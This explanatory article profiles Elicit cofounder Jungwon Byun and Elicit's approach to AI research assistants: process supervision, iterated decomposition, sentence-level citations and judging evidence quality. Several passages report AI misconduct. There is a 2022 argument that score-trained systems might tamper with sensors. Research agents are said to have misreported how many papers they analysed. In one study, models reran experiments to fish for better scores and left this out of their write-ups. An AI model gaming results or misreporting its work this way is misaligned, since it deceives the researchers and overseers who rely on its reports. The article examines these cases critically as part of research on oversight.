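# Jungwon Byun on reliable, transparent AI for scientific research

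## Jungwon Byun, Elicit and the aim of scaling up good reasoning

Jungwon Byun is cofounder and chief operating officer of Elicit, a company in Oakland, California, that makes an AI research assistant for finding, reading and summarising scientific papers. She earned a degree in economics at Yale, worked as a management consultant, and then ran growth at the financial technology company Upstart, where, according to Elicit's *Our team* page, she helped revenue grow fivefold. In 2019 she joined Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, at Ought, a nonprofit lab that studied how AI could help people reason. Stuhlmüller had started Ought before they met, but he said in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview with both of them, that the lab had changed so much since then that it was fair to call her a cofounder. He is now Elicit's chief executive, and the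 two have made much of the public case for the company together.

### Language models and systematic reviews

Elicit runs on language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. In an essay for the OECD, the intergovernmental economics organisation, Byun and Stuhlmüller use GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, to explain how these models work. Given the words "The dog chased the", GPT-3 gives "cat" a 12% probability of being the next word, "man" 6% and "car" 5%. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text from the web, and when it gets this wrong, its parameters are adjusted to make the right continuation more likely.

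Many useful tasks can be framed as text prediction. Byun and Stuhlmüller give the example of a short list of definitions, each followed by the word it defines, with the last word missing. GPT-2, an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued the list with nonsense, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, supplied the right word. Most of the progress had come from more data, more parameters and more computing power, with little change in design, so they expected progress to continue.

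This training does not tie the predicted text to a source, so a language model can produce a fluent statement that its sources do not support, such as a citation of an invented paper or a wrong number credited to a real one. This is usually called hallucination, and it matters a great deal in the kind of work that Elicit set out to automate.

A systematic review searches for all the research on a question, selects studies by fixed criteria and combines their findings. Byun told Latent Space that one typically takes about five people more than a year. The team starts with the widest search it can manage, which may return 10,000 papers. They then screen the papers against the review's criteria, first by abstract and then by full text, which leaves perhaps fifty or a few hundred. During data extraction, they copy set items from each paper, such as sample size or outcome, into a table. Usually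 two people do this and a third checks their work. The last stage, synthesis, uses the table to answer the question. Byun thought systematic reviews were a good candidate for automation because reviewers already design the procedure so that others can repeat it.

### From nonprofit project to company

Byun told Latent Space that the first version of Elicit was a forecasting assistant for geopolitical questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan. After some months, the founders concluded that forecasters had more trouble with the research than with the probabilities. They put up a plain landing page with a form asking visitors why they had come, and the overwhelming answer was literature review. The idea frightened Byun, but she agreed to it on the condition that the team launch a feature every week and try to double its users every month, so that if it failed, it would at least fail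 quickly. Stuhlmüller remembers the first prototype as so bad that the team printed out its irrelevant answers and hung them on the wall.

About 1,500 people a month used Elicit at the end of 2021, and over 200,000 did by September 2023, when Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding. It also announced that it was now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a stated public purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to it (Ought, 2023). An independent board (Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt) made the decision with the help of nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation, and Ought kept an equity stake.

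Byun described the change as uneventful because the nonprofit was already shipping product every week. She also saw little tension between mission and revenue, reasoning that a research tool will not make money unless it helps people discover the truth.

As of October 2026, Elicit offers search over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, automated screening and data extraction for systematic reviews, and a research agent, an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The company says more than 5 million researchers use it. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said the largest group of users is academics and individuals who want a quick synthesis with citations. A smaller group runs full systematic reviews. Elicit's commercial push is in life sciences, where seven of the top 20 companies are customers, according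 to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz. Some of their scientists use it to rank thousands of genes as possible drug targets, while commercial teams use it to justify a new drug to regulators and insurers.

### Why good reasoning, and why researchers first

Elicit's founders have always had a broader aim than speeding up literature reviews. In its October 2023 mission statement, Elicit defines good reasoning as reasoning that reliably leads to true beliefs and good decisions, and argues that it is rare. Governments prepare for pandemics under political pressure, investors copy one another, and some researchers hide data. Exceptions include the systematic reviews of Cochrane, a medical evidence network, and the reports of the UN's climate panel.

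Elicit thought it likely that within 2 to 20 years AI systems would reason at superhuman quality and quantity, so that most thinking might happen in machines. It argued that good reasoning could then become easy enough to apply almost anywhere, but that reasoning could also get worse, because it is easier to train a system to give answers that look good than answers that are well reasoned. Bad decisions would also do the most harm during the transition. Byun made the same point to Latent Space, saying that society was building the most powerful optimiser of its time without having worked out what to point it at. She added that her background was in marketing and that she wanted to do more with AI than generate ads.

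In *Ought's theory of change*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) give two reasons for starting with researchers. High-quality research is a bottleneck for progress in many other fields, and researchers care about how someone reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. The second reason matters because the results of long-range decisions arrive too late to train a system on, so only the quality of the reasoning steps can be judged. The rationale is sensible, but they published it about a year after visitors to the landing page had more or less determined the choice.

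The claim about scarcity is the weak point. Elicit supports it with examples but no measurements, and the examples mix two problems. Sometimes people reason badly because reasoning well is expensive. Hardly anyone can pay five people for a year to answer a question about a rare disease, for example, and AI can clearly help with that. But political pressure and hidden data are problems of motive, and a motivated person may just use cheaper reasoning to make better arguments.

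Ought's staff conceded part of this in a public question session in August 2022. Asked about confirmation bias, they distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who look for it. A tool that makes balanced evidence easy to find should help the first group. Elicit might give the second group a slight advantage for a while, but the staff expected better tools to make misleading arguments easier to expose in the long run.

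The argument is most convincing when a decision has financial stakes and there is more evidence than anyone could read. Byun described such a case in an August television interview, KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026). A research director at one of the largest drug companies, with a team of 40 scientists, used Elicit to map about 16,000 cancer drugs. The director wanted to see which areas were crowded with competitors and which had well-validated biology, and then to weigh a well-understood but crowded area against a novel and riskier one. Byun said there was no exactly right answer to such questions. She did not say what the director decided or how accurate the map was, so the example is stronger evidence of demand for Elicit than of its effect on decisions.

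### What the founders expect of AI in science

In the 2022 OECD essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller imagined a researcher about ten years in the future with a "laboratory" of AI assistants. Some would do what interns do now, such as extracting references and metadata from papers. Others would have more expertise than the researcher and might, for instance, combine the rules of thumb that many experts use to judge a finding and apply them to every paper. Others would assign tasks or check other assistants' work. The researcher would stay in "the architect's seat", able to examine any sub-task and fix it.

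They expected this to save time, open up new kinds of research, and let outsiders use expert findings directly. A policy maker, for example, might understand the research behind a decision in minutes. Much of this has happened sooner than they expected. By June 2026 Stuhlmüller was describing Elicit's research agent as a program that writes instructions for other agents, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that it had redone the computational experiments in one of his old workshop papers in about ten minutes.

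Byun's expectations had grown too. She told KQED that one of her more controversial beliefs is that insight is "just really powerful search". She argued that people make several leaps of inference without noticing how, and that a machine might make such leaps too if someone first mapped all the relationships between findings.

Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, a memo of April 2026, makes a related bet that drug companies could deduce far more from what they already know than they have so far. One of its examples is a link between how a molecule selects its targets and a blood-clot signal that appeared years later in a competitor's safety follow-up. No single person has the time and breadth of knowledge to connect the two.

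Stuhlmüller was more doubtful in 2024. He told Latent Space that models were good at reaching conclusions close to existing ones but weaker at finding surprising connections, because they lacked a good picture of how a field fits together. His view is compatible with Byun's, since she also wants the relationships mapped first, but it implies that most of the difficulty is in the mapping. Search can also only propose a connection. According to the memo, a wrong drug target can look right until a mid-stage trial fails, after three to five years and several hundred million dollars.

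Byun expects clinical trials to remain a bottleneck. To measure overall survival in cancer patients, she said, "you just have to wait 10 years". AI can shorten the work before and after a trial. She thought largely autonomous science was a matter of time, although putting the pieces together could take quite a while. In its memo, Elicit anticipates that if AI multiplies the number of plausible drug targets by ten or more in the meantime, companies will have far more candidates than they can test, and choosing among them will become the hard part.

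Byun told KQED that she worries a lot about job loss and large-scale social change, and that nobody has a good answer to what happens if things become very consolidated and automated. In June she had been more hopeful, telling The Cognitive Revolution that AI would increasingly take the first pass at everything and people would move into evaluating the results. That prediction leaves open how much of this work there will be and who will own the systems.

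### Dangerous research and low-quality papers

Elicit's founders, Byun and Stuhlmüller, raised some of the objections to it themselves in the OECD essay. They warned that tools for researchers may speed up risky work in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. They also described a scenario in which models write well but evaluate evidence badly, and academics under pressure to publish use them to produce poor papers, putting slower, more careful colleagues at a disadvantage. For dangerous research, they proposed steering the technology towards reliably beneficial uses and giving better tools to the people who monitor misuse. For poor papers, they proposed little beyond asking the scientific community to watch for the problem and respond.

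A reader of *Ought's theory of change* asked whether Elicit would help careless organisations and speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that careless people would reason better with Elicit than without it, and that Ought monitored use and favoured altruistic users when deciding whom to work with. It also argued that Elicit could speed up capabilities research a lot only by being extremely useful, in which case it would be extremely useful for safety research too.

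This last reply is weaker than it looks, because if many more people work on capabilities than on safety, the same percentage boost to both widens the gap between them. Ought did say it would concentrate on supporting safety researchers, but admitted it was not yet doing this very well. The reader was still uneasy after the exchange, because powerful actors rarely take such risks seriously, even when they can see them coming, as with pandemics.

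The danger has become more concrete since then. In its 2026 memo, Elicit notes that leading language models had already outperformed PhD virologists at troubleshooting in their own specialty, and cites expert estimates that foreseeable AI capabilities could raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Both points concern leading models in general, and Elicit's own contribution to the risk is probably much smaller. But they make it harder to rely on Ought's 2022 assurance that misuse was fairly tractable because the company could monitor and restrict use.

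### Drug companies and the decisions that matter most

The other objection concerns Elicit's customers. Asked in June 2026 how the original mission was going, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that the decisions governments and big AI projects make as AI transforms everything will matter most, and that "the game is still open" on those. But Elicit concentrates on life sciences, and it could help choose cancer drugs for years without influencing any of those decisions.

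In October 2023, Elicit said it planned to become a general-purpose tool for research and reasoning, and hoped that better reasoning would improve AI policy and coordination as well as technical safety work. It also hoped that users who saw an AI product show its steps would learn to demand the same from other products, which would give the big AI developers a reason to support that transparency. Elicit now markets itself to policy makers and has a head of government partnerships, though neither shows that it has influenced a major decision.

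Byun's argument that mission and revenue converge works well for drug companies, because a company that backs the wrong drug loses money. It is harder to apply to governments, which Elicit says often reason badly because of political pressure and vested interests. Officials in that position may have little use for a more reliable answer.

The company is also less free to ignore the market than it was. In 2022, when the same reader suggested putting less weight on commercial success, Ought could reply that a nonprofit was not obliged to make a commercially successful product. Elicit took on investors the following year. Stuhlmüller seems alert to the risk. He said in June that a company that only chases user metrics will probably not improve the quality of reasoning in the time available.

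## Splitting research into steps that can be checked

Outcome supervision means training or judging an AI system by its final result alone, and process supervision means training or judging it by the steps it takes to reach that result. Byun and Stuhlmüller bet on process supervision while they were at Ought, and Elicit's design still follows from that bet.

### The argument for supervising process

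In a 2022 essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun explained why they wanted to train AI on short tasks, such as deciding whether a paragraph answers a question. Long-range results arrive too late to train on, and good examples of short tasks are much easier to collect. If people can split a long task into short ones (decomposition), AI can help with work whose results nobody can measure yet.

Their other reason was safety. A score only approximates what people want, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that a capable enough system trained to raise a score would eventually be able to do so more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing its job. They thought people might avoid this by giving each part of a system a task they understand and judging it only on that task.

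Ought claimed in *Elicit*, a post from the same year, that supervising process is better for reasoning ability in the short run and better for alignment (keeping AI systems to what people intend) in the long run. The short-run claim was plausible at the time because language models could not do complex tasks in one go. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Ofir Press and others that a model which could answer every part of a question still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. That gap narrowed when the model explicitly asked and answered the follow-up questions.

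Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves pointed out a weakness in the long-run half. A developer can almost always improve a system's results on any single measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then stop meaning anything on their own. Their example was MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. One of its parts looks like a model of the game, but DeepMind trained the parts jointly to win, so that part need not represent the game in a way a person could follow. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that better tools for process supervision would reduce the pressure to train systems this way. One reader asked why a company would keep the parts separate if merging them raised the score, and Stuhlmüller and Byun give no strong answer in the essay.

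### From "Was there a placebo?" to one paragraph

Reppert and colleagues, a team of seven at Ought, tested decomposition on real papers. Byun managed the project with Stuhlmüller, who also ran the study described here. The task was to say whether a randomised trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Reviewers need to know this because comparing a treatment with a placebo usually gives stronger evidence than comparing it with no treatment, especially if participants cannot tell whether they got the treatment or the placebo.

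In one of the trials, communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania received either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. Ought's program searched for the answer in two ways.

One branch of the program examined the groups in the trial. The model compared paragraphs in pairs to find those most likely to list the groups, named and described each group, and flagged one that looked like a placebo group. The program then had the model check whether participants could tell which group they were in. The result was yes, so this branch returned "unclear".

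The other way was to ask the model about each paragraph in turn, whether the trial used a placebo, going by that paragraph alone. The model answered yes for a paragraph that described the placebo as the drug's liquid base without the drug, in an identically labelled bottle. A fixed rule then combined the answers. Any "no" would have made the final answer "no", but there was none, so a single "yes" was enough for the program to conclude that the trial had used a placebo.

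A reader can see a probable mistake in the record of these steps but not in the final answer. Identical bottles are meant to stop participants from telling the groups apart, so the model's answer that they could was almost certainly wrong. In other trials too, whenever the group-based branch found a likely placebo, it also answered that participants might have noticed the difference. Almost all of the improvement came from the question about single paragraphs.

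### What the 2023 experiments found

The team's method, iterated decomposition, starts with the simplest split, such as "find the relevant paragraph, then answer from it". The developers run it on papers for which they already have correct answers, look for the step that caused each failure, improve it and repeat. To find the failing step, they built ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, which records every call to the model with its inputs and outputs.

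They tried this on three tasks: placebos, the flow of participants through a trial, and a public set of questions about papers on language processing. They started from the method Elicit then used to answer questions about papers. All the results come from test items the team had held back.

| Task | Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: was there one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
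| Placebo: what was it? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Participant flow: which experiments? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Participant flow: which groups? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Participant flow: did people stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence for decomposition than they look. A simple search for keywords like "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first task, and with 48 trials, the gap between that and 98% is two trials. The keyword search got only 10% on describing the placebo, however, and Reppert and colleagues argue that it would not work on vaguer questions.

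Adding steps also did not reliably help. On the question of whether people stuck to the treatment, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but an extra step that pruned the chosen paragraphs lowered it to 54%. The team reached 70% by showing the model examples of good answers.

Much of the benefit came from working around the model's limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Most papers are longer than that, so the program had to find the right passages for the model. That limit has since gone away, and by June 2026 Stuhlmüller was talking about models that take in a million tokens, although he doubted that one could reason coherently about 5,000 papers just because it had been given them all.

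The developers also had the correct answers throughout. They showed that inspecting steps helps people debug a system, but they did not test whether it helps someone judge an answer when nobody knows the correct one. In 2022, the main reason for wanting process supervision was to help people judge such answers.

### A program that the model writes

Elicit's first systematic review product followed a fixed sequence of steps, but the founders had always wanted something more flexible. In its 2022 post, Ought imagined a researcher asking how caffeine affects longevity. Elicit would draft a procedure that took the 1,000 most relevant papers, kept those published after 2015, and then kept only randomised trials on humans with at least 100 participants. The researcher could change the procedure before it ran and inspect any step afterwards.

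Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the company began rebuilding Elicit along these lines in March or April 2025. She said the problem was how to keep the transparency and consistency of fixed steps without losing the models' flexibility and power. To solve it, Elicit designed its own small programming language. The research agent reads a request and writes a program in this language. The program calls fixed reasoning operations, such as screening a paper or extracting data from it, and ordinary software runs it.

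A model working through a long list by itself can stop early or change its approach halfway. A program that loops over the list avoids both problems. Byun said a user could run a process over 10,000 documents, drugs or genes, and number 5 would get the same process as number 9,999. She added that "there's just no other model that can make that guarantee".

"The same process" here means the same operations with the same instructions. The model carrying out an operation still has to interpret each paper and may interpret two similar papers differently, so repeatability has to be tested separately.

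Elicit also gave up part of the original idea in the redesign. Stuhlmüller said that it still does some fine-tuning, mostly for efficiency, but does not train its own foundation model. The models that carry out its steps come from other companies, which he believes train them on outcomes. He guessed that those companies put a lot of effort into grading final reports and little into grading the process behind them. Elicit therefore applies process supervision to how it uses models, while the 2022 safety argument was largely about how to train them. Its success as a product is little evidence for or against that argument.

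### Why replaying every step does not scale

Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that Ought built ICE because it expected the records of what models do to become too long for people to debug. She thought ICE was probably the first tool of its kind. The main lesson she took from it was that going through the steps in order is a poor way to check them. Doing so repeats the work of producing the answer, so it becomes impractical just when AI is most useful. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 extractions would take more than 330 hours.

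She wants independent checks instead. A consistency check tests whether an answer contradicts the system's other answers. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusion changes when an input or assumption changes. Stuhlmüller gave an example of a model failing such a test. The model might estimate that a clinical trial has a 30% chance of failing, but it will change that estimate when someone mentions almost any consideration, even one it should already have taken into account. An expert would mostly reply that they had already thought of it.

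This is a change from the simplest version of the 2022 argument, in which people trust a system because they can see its steps. But the record of steps is still useful because it lets someone go straight to a suspicious result and find out where it came from.

Some records of a model's work are more trustworthy than others. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Reppert and colleagues suggest a stricter design in which one call to the model writes the reasoning and another has to answer from it, without other information that would solve the task directly. This ensures that the reasoning contributed to the answer. Stuhlmüller also values tool calls, the logged actions a model takes, such as opening part of a file. If the log shows that a model never opened a paper's methods section, he knows not to trust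 its view of the methods, regardless of its chain of thought.

### The case for general methods

The best argument against this approach is that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, only for general methods with more data and computing power to overtake it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded in 2022 that end-to-end training had already far outperformed structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Reppert and colleagues went further the next year, predicting that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

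That is roughly what happened with raw capability. In January 2025 Elicit was still arguing that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could not produce safe, long-term intelligence. Models trained largely this way now lead the field. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

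Decomposition can also hold a strong model back. It limits the system to methods that the person writing the steps has thought of, and errors can enter whenever one step passes its result to the next. Complicated procedures are not always easy to understand, either. One reader of the 2022 essay argued that he could predict the behaviour of a system trained for a known outcome better than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. The placebo program is a small example of structure becoming outdated, since much of it was written to work around a model that could not read a whole paper.

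Elicit has accepted much of this. Byun said that making the system too deterministic would go against the bitter lesson, and the model now writes the procedure that Ought's developers used to write by hand. People still disagree about whether a very capable model needs an external procedure at all.

### When an answer cannot be checked on its own

That depends mostly on whether someone can check the answer without seeing the work. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line regardless of how the model found it, and it can check code by running a set of tests. Outcome supervision works very well for such tasks, and insisting on readable steps may only slow the model down.

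Stuhlmüller's counterexample is the question of whether any paper refutes a given claim. If the model finds one, the user can read it. But if the model reports that there is none, the answer contains nothing to check, so the user has to know where the model looked and whether that search would have found such a paper. Much of a systematic review depends on negative findings like this.

Developers can partly get around the problem by testing a search system on questions where experts have already identified the relevant papers, then trusting it on new questions because of its track record. This is outcome supervision again, and it works as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. A record of the search also has limits, because it shows which searches the system ran but not whether they were the right ones. Stuhlmüller expects such questions to stay harder for models only "for a while",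 and considers the choice between checking outputs and checking process still open.

Current evidence fits his distinction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that such tasks cover only a narrow part of research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

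Stuhlmüller also said that Elicit's team had asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit's own, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team then asked how many papers the agents had actually analysed, it was told the number was not 100. He blamed training on outcomes, because a user who saw only the finished analysis would not have noticed the discrepancy.

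The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from a company that sells the remedy, and it leaves out any counts and how Elicit's own agent performed. The evidence also consists of the agents' own admissions, and an agent that misreports its work the first time may do so again when questioned. A log of the papers each agent opened would have been much better evidence.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Owen and Bye, at Epoch AI, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the original's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better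 checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, and the transcripts helped reveal this. This supports inspecting the process even when a task has a measurable result. It gives less support to Elicit's solution, because a fixed program, like an agent, can rerun an experiment until it gets a good result by chance. The evidence also comes from a single machine learning task, which is fairly different from reviewing medical papers.

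### What the same-process guarantee is worth

Byun's claim that no other model can guarantee the same process for every item was already doubtful when she made it. Moments earlier in the same interview, Stuhlmüller had said he thought a recent Anthropic feature had similar properties, although he had not followed it closely. Anthropic launched the feature on 28 May, according to Fagan's *Claude Code Adds Multi-Agent 'Dynamic Workflows' Feature*.

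He was right. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes a script that separate software then runs. The script can send one agent to each item on a list, and users can read it before it starts, save it and run it again. Byun's statement may still hold for a model working alone, but not for one used with this kind of software. Elicit's advantage has to come from how good its operations and databases are.

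The documentation also shows how a uniform process can still miss items. If an agent fails on one item, the script gets an empty result, which Anthropic's sample script drops. Someone who starts with 10,000 papers could end up with 9,950 without knowing it, unless the script reports the difference.

Errors in the steps also add up. Suppose an answer depends on five steps, each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the whole chain is right 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%. With twenty steps, it would be about 67%. Accuracy falls less if the errors cluster in the same difficult papers, and in the best case the five-step chain stays at 98%. An extra check can also catch mistakes, as the paragraph question did in the placebo example, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the step it checks. In 2022, Ought planned for this kind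 of error correction.

A process applied uniformly can still make mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 documents, and a reviewer who spot-checks 100 of those documents at random has a 37% chance of finding none. If the mistakes have a common cause, they may all push the result in the same direction, which is worse for a review than scattered mistakes that partly cancel out.

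Errors with a common cause are at least easier to find and fix. Reppert and colleagues examined the 64 errors their starting method made about whether people stuck to a treatment. In 51 of them, the method had missed information that was in the paper, and all 51 came from the step that chose which paragraph to read. With better selection and worked examples, these misses fell to 18, although cases where the method reported information that was not there rose from 6 to 12.

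## Citations, hallucination and judging the quality of evidence

People usually find errors like these by comparing a system's answers with the papers, and Elicit has cited its sources from the start to make that easier. Byun told KQED that citation seemed obvious because the builders themselves needed to know whether the output was correct or hallucinated. Researchers turned out to need the same thing. In their OECD essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller complained that GPT-3 gave coherent answers to research questions but left researchers no way to judge them.

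### How a sentence-level citation works

A sentence-level citation links a claim to the passage that supports it, rather than to a whole paper as an ordinary citation does. Byun told Latent Space in 2024 that users can click on a claim Elicit has written, see the relevant passage highlighted in the paper, and judge in context whether the passage supports it.

This can save a lot of time. If a report makes 40 claims, each from a different paper, checking them all at 30 seconds per highlighted passage takes 20 minutes. Searching each paper for 20 minutes instead would take more than 13 hours.

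Elicit has had to change how it finds the passage that supports an answer. When models could not read a whole paper, Elicit selected a relevant chunk and had the model answer from it, so the chunk was the source. Once models could read whole papers, Byun said, Elicit had to look for the supporting text after the model had answered. The highlighted passage may therefore not be the one the model relied on. Stuhlmüller said the link would ideally be causal, meaning the model would not have made the claim without that passage. A developer can approximate this by deleting the passage and asking again, but that is expensive.

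Readers who only want to know whether the paper supports the claim can mostly ignore this. But a search for supporting text tends to return the passage that most resembles the claim, even if nothing in the paper supports it, so readers still have to read the passage to check.

### From invented papers to unsupported claims

Byun thinks hallucinations have become harder to catch. Early models invented papers, which anyone could discover by searching for the title. She told KQED in August 2026 that a model may now link to a real paper that does not contain the information, and the user has to read the whole paper to find out. One of the programme's hosts added that the most dangerous hallucination is one where the paper, author and subject are right but one digit in an important number is wrong.

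This history applies more to general chatbots than to Elicit. Elicit retrieved real papers from a database before summarising them, so its users faced the subtler error from the beginning. In a user guide that April, Ought (2022) warned that a summary could contain what the model rated as likely in general instead of what was in the abstract. It advised users to treat Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate and check it against the papers.

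Byun told Latent Space in 2024 that early models hallucinated because nobody had trained them to be faithful to a text. They tended to answer the question rather than report what the text said about it, so Elicit had to train them to do the latter. In early 2023 Elicit wrote down principles for a good summary, including that everything in it must appear in the abstract, and used them to fine-tune an open-source model.

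By June 2026 she was more confident. She told The Cognitive Revolution that general models will cite sources if pushed, but that those sources sometimes don't exist. She said Elicit avoids this because it is built on the assumption that every claim needs at least one citation from a vetted database. In August she described Elicit's claims as always "grounded by the ground truth".

If every citation has to match a database record, the cited papers will exist, but the model can still misread them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, made this point in *Recap of AI powered search tool* (2024), after Byun gave a webinar at the university in February 2024. He wrote that tools like Elicit prevent hallucination only in the sense that the papers they cite are real, and that they could still misstate the findings.

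General chatbots also still invent sources. Byun told KQED that Claude still gives her detailed numbers and, when she asks where they came from, says they came from nowhere. UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, who thought OpenAI was making good but small steps and that its models still didn't say "I don't know" often enough. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites a much more encouraging result by Volk and others, who found that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented. But they asked about scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, which are probably the easiest case, whereas people tend to commission reviews of questions that are still in dispute.

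A quick search may also be a less reliable way to check that a paper exists than it used to be. According to Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust*, published papers have cited hallucinated papers, and Google Scholar treats those citations as a sign of quality. An invented paper could look real until someone tries to open it.

### What a reader can check by following the link

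A cited claim can mislead if its source does not exist or does not contain the claim, if the study was unsound, or if other studies contradict it. For example, a hypothetical report might claim that a drug cut the risk of stroke by 34% in patients over 65, and link to a sentence in a 2021 trial.

| Question | What the reader learns from the link |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, the paper opens. |
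| Does it contain the statement? | Yes, the highlighted sentence gives the 34% figure for that age group. |
| Is the study sound? | The sentence gives no clue. Several pages earlier, the methods section shows that the researchers tested the drug in twelve groups of patients, and this was the only one with a clear benefit. |
| Did the report leave out contrary studies? | The link cannot show this. Two larger trials found no benefit, and the report cites neither. |

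If the twelve groups were independent, a useless drug would pass the usual 5% significance test in at least one of them 46% of the time, and a reader who checked only the link would miss this problem.

Georgios Tsatsaronis, a data science executive at the publisher Elsevier, similarly distinguishes whether an answer is true to its sources from whether it is factually correct in *Preventing AI hallucinations in our research and health tools*. He notes that an answer can follow its sources closely and still be completely wrong. Elsevier also sells research tools, but the distinction applies to any tool.

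Omissions are the hardest problem because they often happen before the model writes anything. Tay reported that, at the time of Byun's webinar, the summary at the top of Elicit's results used only the abstracts of the top eight papers, or the top four in the free version. A contrary study ranked ninth could not affect the summary, nor could a caveat that appeared only in a paper's full text. Elicit has since been rebuilt to search and screen far more papers, which makes such omissions less likely, but a reader still cannot tell from a list of citations what the search missed.

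A requirement to cite can also make a model answer when it should decline. Tay's *Things I am still wondering about* describes an older test on news stories. Researchers gave ChatGPT passages that did not answer the question and told it to decline when this happened, but it did so only 25% of the time. Tay thinks a model in this situation may make accurately cited statements that don't address the question, but he considers this less serious because people can see it happening.

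### Judging whether a study is any good

In 2022, Ought admitted that Elicit summarised the findings of good and bad studies in the same way. The tool could show users rough signs of quality, such as a paper's journal, citation count, sample size and study type, but it could not yet judge which of two papers was more trustworthy.

Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that people judge research by citation counts, journal prestige and whether they know the author. She considers these poor shortcuts, and noted that one of the foundational papers on CRISPR gene editing appeared in a lower-tier journal. She wants the system to assess a study's content, including its methods, what it controlled for and its statistical techniques. The AI makes a best guess, which the researcher can override.

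She leaves room for researchers to override the tool because standards differ between fields. She told KQED that a study of two people would be very strange in a field with huge randomised trials, but may be all anyone can do for a rare disease. Elicit lets researchers decide, for example, whether to accept case studies or to require at least 1,000 participants.

This is right for choosing which studies to include. It is less helpful for deciding how much to believe them, because a study of two patients is just as uncertain when nothing better exists. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the opposite problem. An oncologist had told him there was "no evidence" for treatments that Labenz thought had some evidence, though not from a randomised trial. A good system has to include weak studies and make clear that they are weak.

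Reading the methods is better than counting citations, but a model can only assess the methods that a paper reports. It cannot detect data that the researchers hid or a procedure they described but did not follow. Reputation is a crude measure, but it sometimes reflects these problems. Users also still want such shortcuts, and Byun said at the 2024 webinar that Elicit planned to let them filter papers by journal.

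The problem has grown as Elicit has added sources other than academic papers, such as company filings. Byun acknowledged in June that the research agent still had a relatively "fuzzy" understanding of which sources were better. She wanted to make this more structured and have Elicit take a firmer view of quality for non-expert users.

### How confident to be in a claim

Byun also wants Elicit to show how well the evidence supports each claim. A reader would see that one claim about a treatment is, say, 99% likely to be true, while another rests on conflicting results. Unlike a link to a source, a confidence level can take account of weak methods and contrary studies.

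Elicit had a narrower version of this by 2024. It used models' confidence ratings for extracted values, such as a study's sample size, to flag doubtful ones for users to check first. Sometimes a second model rated the first one's answer. A Latent Space host said he had found such ratings unreliable because models "hallucinated their own uncertainty". Byun replied that Elicit had found them fairly well calibrated, though calibration varied by model. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be correct are correct.

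Flagging uncertain values can help users find errors, but some will remain. Suppose Elicit extracts 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and flags 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. A user who checks and corrects only the flagged values still has 20 errors left, all in values extracted with high confidence.

Confidence in a whole claim is much harder to test. A developer can check a sample size by opening the paper, but whether a treatment works may stay unsettled for years. The developer could give the system only the evidence published before a large trial and compare its confidence with the result, but the model may have learned the result in training. Stuhlmüller's complaint that models change their probabilities too easily also applies here. If the search missed the two contrary trials in the stroke example, a high confidence level would make the mistake worse.

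### Agreeable models and one-sided searches

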